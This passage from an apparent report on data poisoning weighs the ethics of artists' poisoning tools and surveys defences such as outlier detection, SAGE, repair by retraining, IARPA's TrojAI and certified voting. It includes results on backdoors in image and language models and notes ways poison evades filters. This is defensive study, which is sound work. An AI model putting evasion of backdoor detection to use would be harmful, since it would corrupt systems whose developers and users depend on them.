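One argument for poisoning is that artists lack alternatives. Shan and colleagues point out that companies can ignore robots.txt and opt-out lists, and that artists cannot check whether they complied. Fast Company Middle East adds that a robots.txt file may keep out search engines, which makes artists less visible, and that staying offline is unrealistic for people who live by showing their work. Poisoning gives artists some leverage, because a company that wants reliable images can ask permission and get clean ones. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's writing style, similarly describes data poisoning as a response to unequal data ownership and privacy violations.

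The main objection is that poisoning also harms people who scraped nothing. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that the worse answers caused by poisoned training data hurt users and society as well as the AI company. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* likewise warns of collateral damage.

The argument from consent is strongest for Nightshade, because a poisoned picture still looks normal to everyone who views it and does harm only if somebody trains on it. The likely harm is a flawed generated image, such as a badly drawn dog. By contrast, Poison Fountain's faulty code could end up in software used by people who have never heard of the project. Its organisers also can't rely on the argument about bargaining, because they want to damage AI systems, not to obtain a licence. They have to argue that AI is dangerous enough to justify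 the harm. A false report of a death misleads anyone who believes it, whether they read it on Reddit or in a search summary. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group that posted it because the group's posts are clearly satire, but the summary repeated the claim without the jokes that made this obvious.

The argument from bargaining power also depends on poison being expensive for companies to avoid. If large developers can remove it cheaply, as LightShed suggests for pictures, most of the remaining damage would fall on small developers who don't filter their data and on the people who use their models.

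Website owners who mainly want to drive crawlers away have a milder option. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, leads unwanted crawlers into a maze of generated pages. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that the company fills these pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the website, to waste the crawler's time without spreading falsehoods. This approach has not been proven to prevent misinformation in practice.

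## Removing or outvoting poisoned samples

Hash checks on downloaded images, delayed Wikipedia snapshots and pooling several workers' labels each guard one route into a training set. A developer who has already gathered data from many sources may suspect that some of it is poisoned without knowing which samples. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act. The developer can look for suspicious samples and delete them before training, or limit the influence of poisoned samples during training. After training, the developer can test the model for a backdoor and try to remove it.

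### Outliers among a model's features

A developer can look for poison automatically by training a model on the suspect data and examining the features φ(x) it computes for each training image. Suppose the data contains stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled "speed limit sign". The model gives these pictures the same label as genuine speed-limit signs, but it relies on the sticker instead of the sign, so the two groups tend to lie in different parts of feature space.

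Activation clustering, a method from 2018, splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison. SPECTRE, from 2021, looks for subtler differences. It estimates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of a class's features in a way that a few outliers can't distort much, then rescales each image's features to

z = Σ^(−1/2) (φ(x) − μ).

After rescaling, the features of clean images vary by about the same amount in every direction. If clean speed-limit signs hardly differed in some direction before rescaling, even a small shift in that direction now stands out. SPECTRE removes the images that deviate most.

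Feature collision requires a different check. Deep k-NN compares each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. It would flag an image labelled "dog" whose neighbours are labelled "bird".

None of these methods needs an example of poison, so they rely on assumptions about what it looks like. A method that removes outliers can discard clean but unusual photographs and miss poison that resembles the rest of its class. In tests by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, activation clustering cut the success rate of the *Narcissus* backdoor from 91% to 4%, but also lowered clean accuracy by five percentage points. It had almost no effect on a patch trigger in pictures chosen by the *Wicked Oddities* method, where the backdoor still worked 89% of the time.

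Many other methods compare the data with a set of images, often 100 to 10,000, that someone has verified as clean. Such a set is hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered features and correct labels. The cited work also found that five defences of this type stopped working when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One of them failed with a single poisoned image among 100.

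### Twenty-two verified pictures

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, needs far fewer verified images, but some of them must be poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the standard verified set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.

A set of 22 is much too small to train a detector on, so the features come from a network trained separately on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Its training rewards it for giving similar features to pictures of the same class. SAGE then compares every picture x in the suspect data with every verified picture v. Let sim(x, v) be the cosine of the angle between their features, and let τ be a number that controls how much the closest matches count. The estimated probability that x is poison is

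(sum of exp(τ · sim(x, v)) over the verified poison images) / (the same sum over all verified images).

SAGE deletes the picture if the result is at least 0.5. Since there are ten times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, this happens only if the picture resembles the poisoned examples considerably more than the clean ones. If τ is 13 and a picture x is equally similar to all the clean examples, its similarity to the two poison images must be higher by at least log(10)/13, or about 0.18. The paper's appendix also gives τ as 3.5, which would raise the required difference to 0.66. Once the feature network exists, checking 50,000 pictures takes four minutes.

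Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set. The first three attacks in the table are targeted. The figures for each come from 20 trials in which the attack changed pixel values by at most 16.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SAGE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
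| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 0% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| *Narcissus* backdoor | 91% | 13% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, patch | 90% | 27% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, blended image | 94% | 46% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Against the targeted attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poison images on average, and deleted between 1.5% and 2% of the dataset. Between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. EPIC, an older method, also cut gradient matching's success rate to 5%, but it deleted about 20,000 images.

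The gradient-matching results are odd, however, because deleting fewer than 900 of 50,000 images should not lower accuracy by five points. Deep k-NN deleted only about 225 images, 39 of them poison, yet accuracy fell just as much, and the attack's success rate dropped from 95% to 10% with 461 poison images still in place. A difference in how the defended and undefended networks were trained would explain both effects, in which case cleaning caused only part of the drop in attack success.

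On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poison images, but Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 30% (six of 20 trials) to 10% (two of 20). SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues gave it two verified clean images from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the verified images at random.

The biggest obstacle in practice is finding the first two poison images. At a poison rate of 1%, an expert would have to examine about 200 pictures on average and recognise the poison on sight. In the simulated attack on LAION-400M described earlier, one image in 400,000 was poisoned for each target, so the expert would need to examine about 800,000. An investigation into a known attack could supply examples with less searching, but only of that attack. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poison images less alike, so that two would reveal little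 about the rest. They did not test this, or what happens if a poison image ends up among the verified clean ones.

Cleaning can also fail for text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poison in fine-tuning data for language models survived 11 defences applied to the data.

### Further training on trusted data

If poison gets past the cleaning stage, the developer can still try to repair the model. The simplest repair is to continue training on a smaller set of trusted data. Truong and colleagues, whose four triggers appeared earlier, set aside a clean set a quarter of the size of the poisoned one. These are some of their results for ResNet-50 and NasNet, two of their three networks:

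| Dataset and trigger | Network | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, black square | ResNet-50 | 75% | 8% |
| Flowers, black square | NasNet | 65% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, wavy stripes | ResNet-50 | 90% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, wavy stripes | NasNet | 63% | 8% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The repair was less dependable against patterns that covered the whole image at high opacity.

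The linear classifier from the section on visible patterns suggests why this repair is unreliable. Its trigger pixel is dark in every clean image, so further training on clean images would leave the pixel's weight, and with it the backdoor, unchanged. In a deep network, the same weights help to detect both triggers and ordinary features, so training on clean images also disturbs the backdoor. The amount of disturbance depends on the network and the trigger, and it also varied among the language-model backdoors described earlier.

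Other repairs try to damage the backdoor. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then retrains the rest. Selective amnesia first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its proper task. It then restores that ability by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

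*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments, covering eight attacks, three datasets and four network architectures. The defender had the model and a few clean images, but no examples of poison. Many methods gave some protection, but how much varied considerably between settings. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. Designers had usually tested their methods on only a few attacks and datasets, so a method's success in its original paper was weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

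### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to find and repair backdoored models was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results. The programme focused on organisations that get a finished model from someone else and can't inspect its training data. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

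Two approaches to detection did best. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to inputs that makes a model give the same wrong answer on many of them, since a backdoored model should need a smaller change than a clean one. The organisers scored detectors by the probability that a random backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In five rounds on image classifiers, the best inversion method scored between 0.86 and 0.93.

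Trigger inversion takes a lot of computing power and assumes the trigger is small and consistent. It also produces false alarms, because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors. Detectors that worked for images usually needed substantial changes to work for text.

An attacker who gets only a little poison into the data may end up with an unreliable backdoor, and the evidence is mixed on whether such backdoors are harder to find. In a 2024 detection round on language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The organisers then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case the detector did no better than guessing. The drop was much smaller in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the median score fell by less than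 0.05.

IARPA added repair to the programme in 2022. For backdoored classifiers, the organisers measured it with a score called fidelity:

(share of the attack's success that the repair removes) × (clean accuracy after repair / clean accuracy before).

A repair that cut attack success from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90% would score 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. For models without a backdoor, the score is the second factor alone, so a repair that lowers their clean accuracy scores worse.

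In the image round, simple pruning of weights scored 0.52. A newer method, which corrects the model's internal activations while it processes a picture, scored 0.97 in one table and 0.94 in the text. But it learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, so we can't tell from the score how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of backdoor. Tele-LoRA, another newer method, uses a language model's activations on harmless sentences to predict a small correction to the model's weights. It too learns from models with known backdoors.

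Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. Repair can lower the attack success rate, but the defender can't be certain that no backdoor remains. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

### A guarantee from a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against poisoning without having to find the poisoned samples. It splits the training set into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each sample determines its part, so adding or removing other samples can't move it to a different one. Each model then votes on the class of a new picture, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

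Because a sample belongs to only one part, adding or removing it can change at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Let n₁ and n₂ be their vote counts, and let s be 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The answer stays the same under any

(n₁ − n₂ − s) / 2

additions and removals, rounded down. (If a third class has nearly as many votes as the runner-up, the calculation has to include it too.)

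Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 votes for "stop sign" and 60 for "speed limit sign". After 44 hostile changes, the count is at worst 106 to 104, and "stop sign" still wins. A 45th change could produce a tie at 105, so if ties go to "speed limit sign", the guarantee covers 44 changes. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version, which may fall into a different part of the training set and affect a second model. The guarantee therefore covers only 22 altered samples.

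The guarantee holds however the attacker makes the poison, even if the attacker knows everything about the models. It also applies when the developer starts from the suspect data, which is all the developer has. If an attacker added at most 44 of those samples, models trained without them would have given the same answer. The developer still has to assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples. For a backdoor, the guarantee means that the poison did not change the answer to a picture with the trigger, but the trigger might also have fooled clean models.

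### The price in accuracy

Each model in the vote sees only a small part of the data and so makes more mistakes. The last column gives the number of additions and removals under which at least half of the test images would still certainly get the right answer:

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
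| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |

When CIFAR-10 is split among 250 models, each trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time. On average, about 88 of the 250 vote correctly, so the majority of 150 in the example would be unusual. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images, so no number of changes meets the standard. The best guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers nine added images or four altered ones, whereas the gradient-matching attacks described earlier altered 500.

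The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest annotator might. In that case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn features from all the pictures, without their labels, and divide only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models together reached 89.0% accuracy. For at least half of the test images, they tolerated 392 wrong training labels, about 0.8% of the total.

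Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the original method on all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They also measured how well voting works beyond its guarantee, using dirty-label backdoors with either a square patch of 16 by 16 pixels or a single black pixel:

| Models | Clean accuracy | Patch, 32 poison images | Patch, 128 poison images | Single pixel, 1,281 poison images |
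|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 70.3% | 95.0% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 54.2% | 90.8% | 15.5% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 0.4% |

The last three columns give attack success rates. The guarantee for 16 models covers at most eight changes, yet the vote almost eliminated a backdoor with 1,281 poison images. Splitting the data leaves the poison rate in each part about the same but divides the poison count by 16. Each model therefore saw only about 80 images with the black pixel, too few to learn such a faint trigger. The large patch was easier to learn, and with 384 poison images it worked 97% of the time despite the vote.

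Wang and Feizi limited the computing power needed by using narrower networks as the number of models grew. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. The main difficulty was accuracy, which fell from 52.5% to 18.3%, a drop that a developer is unlikely to accept. They suggest setting the number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of samples that one model needs to reach an acceptable accuracy. Easy tasks with plenty of data, such as recognising digits, can therefore use many more models than hard ones.

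The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, even if they all agree. The simulated attack on LAION-400M replaced 1,000 images for each target. Each replacement counts twice, so a guarantee against that attack would take at least 4,000 models, each trained on about 100,000 captioned images, a thirtieth of the number in Conceptual Captions. Covering the 41,000 images that an attacker could control for about $60 a year would take at least 164,000 models, each trained on about 2,500 images.

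Later variants improve the guarantee without removing this limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), for example, does so by reusing each sample in several models in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a maximum amount of poison that any defence could withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting already comes within a constant factor of that maximum, provided the developer uses the learning method that needs the least data. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

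### Official guidance

In May 2025 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued guidance on AI data security with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where their data came from, and check it with hashes and digital signatures. These measures make it harder to alter data after publication, but they do less against poison that was there from the start, as with the Wikipedia dumps.

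Reese and colleagues likewise advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard. They recommend choosing data carefully, checking where models come from, filtering inputs while a model is in use, and continuously monitoring for unusual behaviour. For critical systems, they also want a dedicated team to attack each model before it goes into service.
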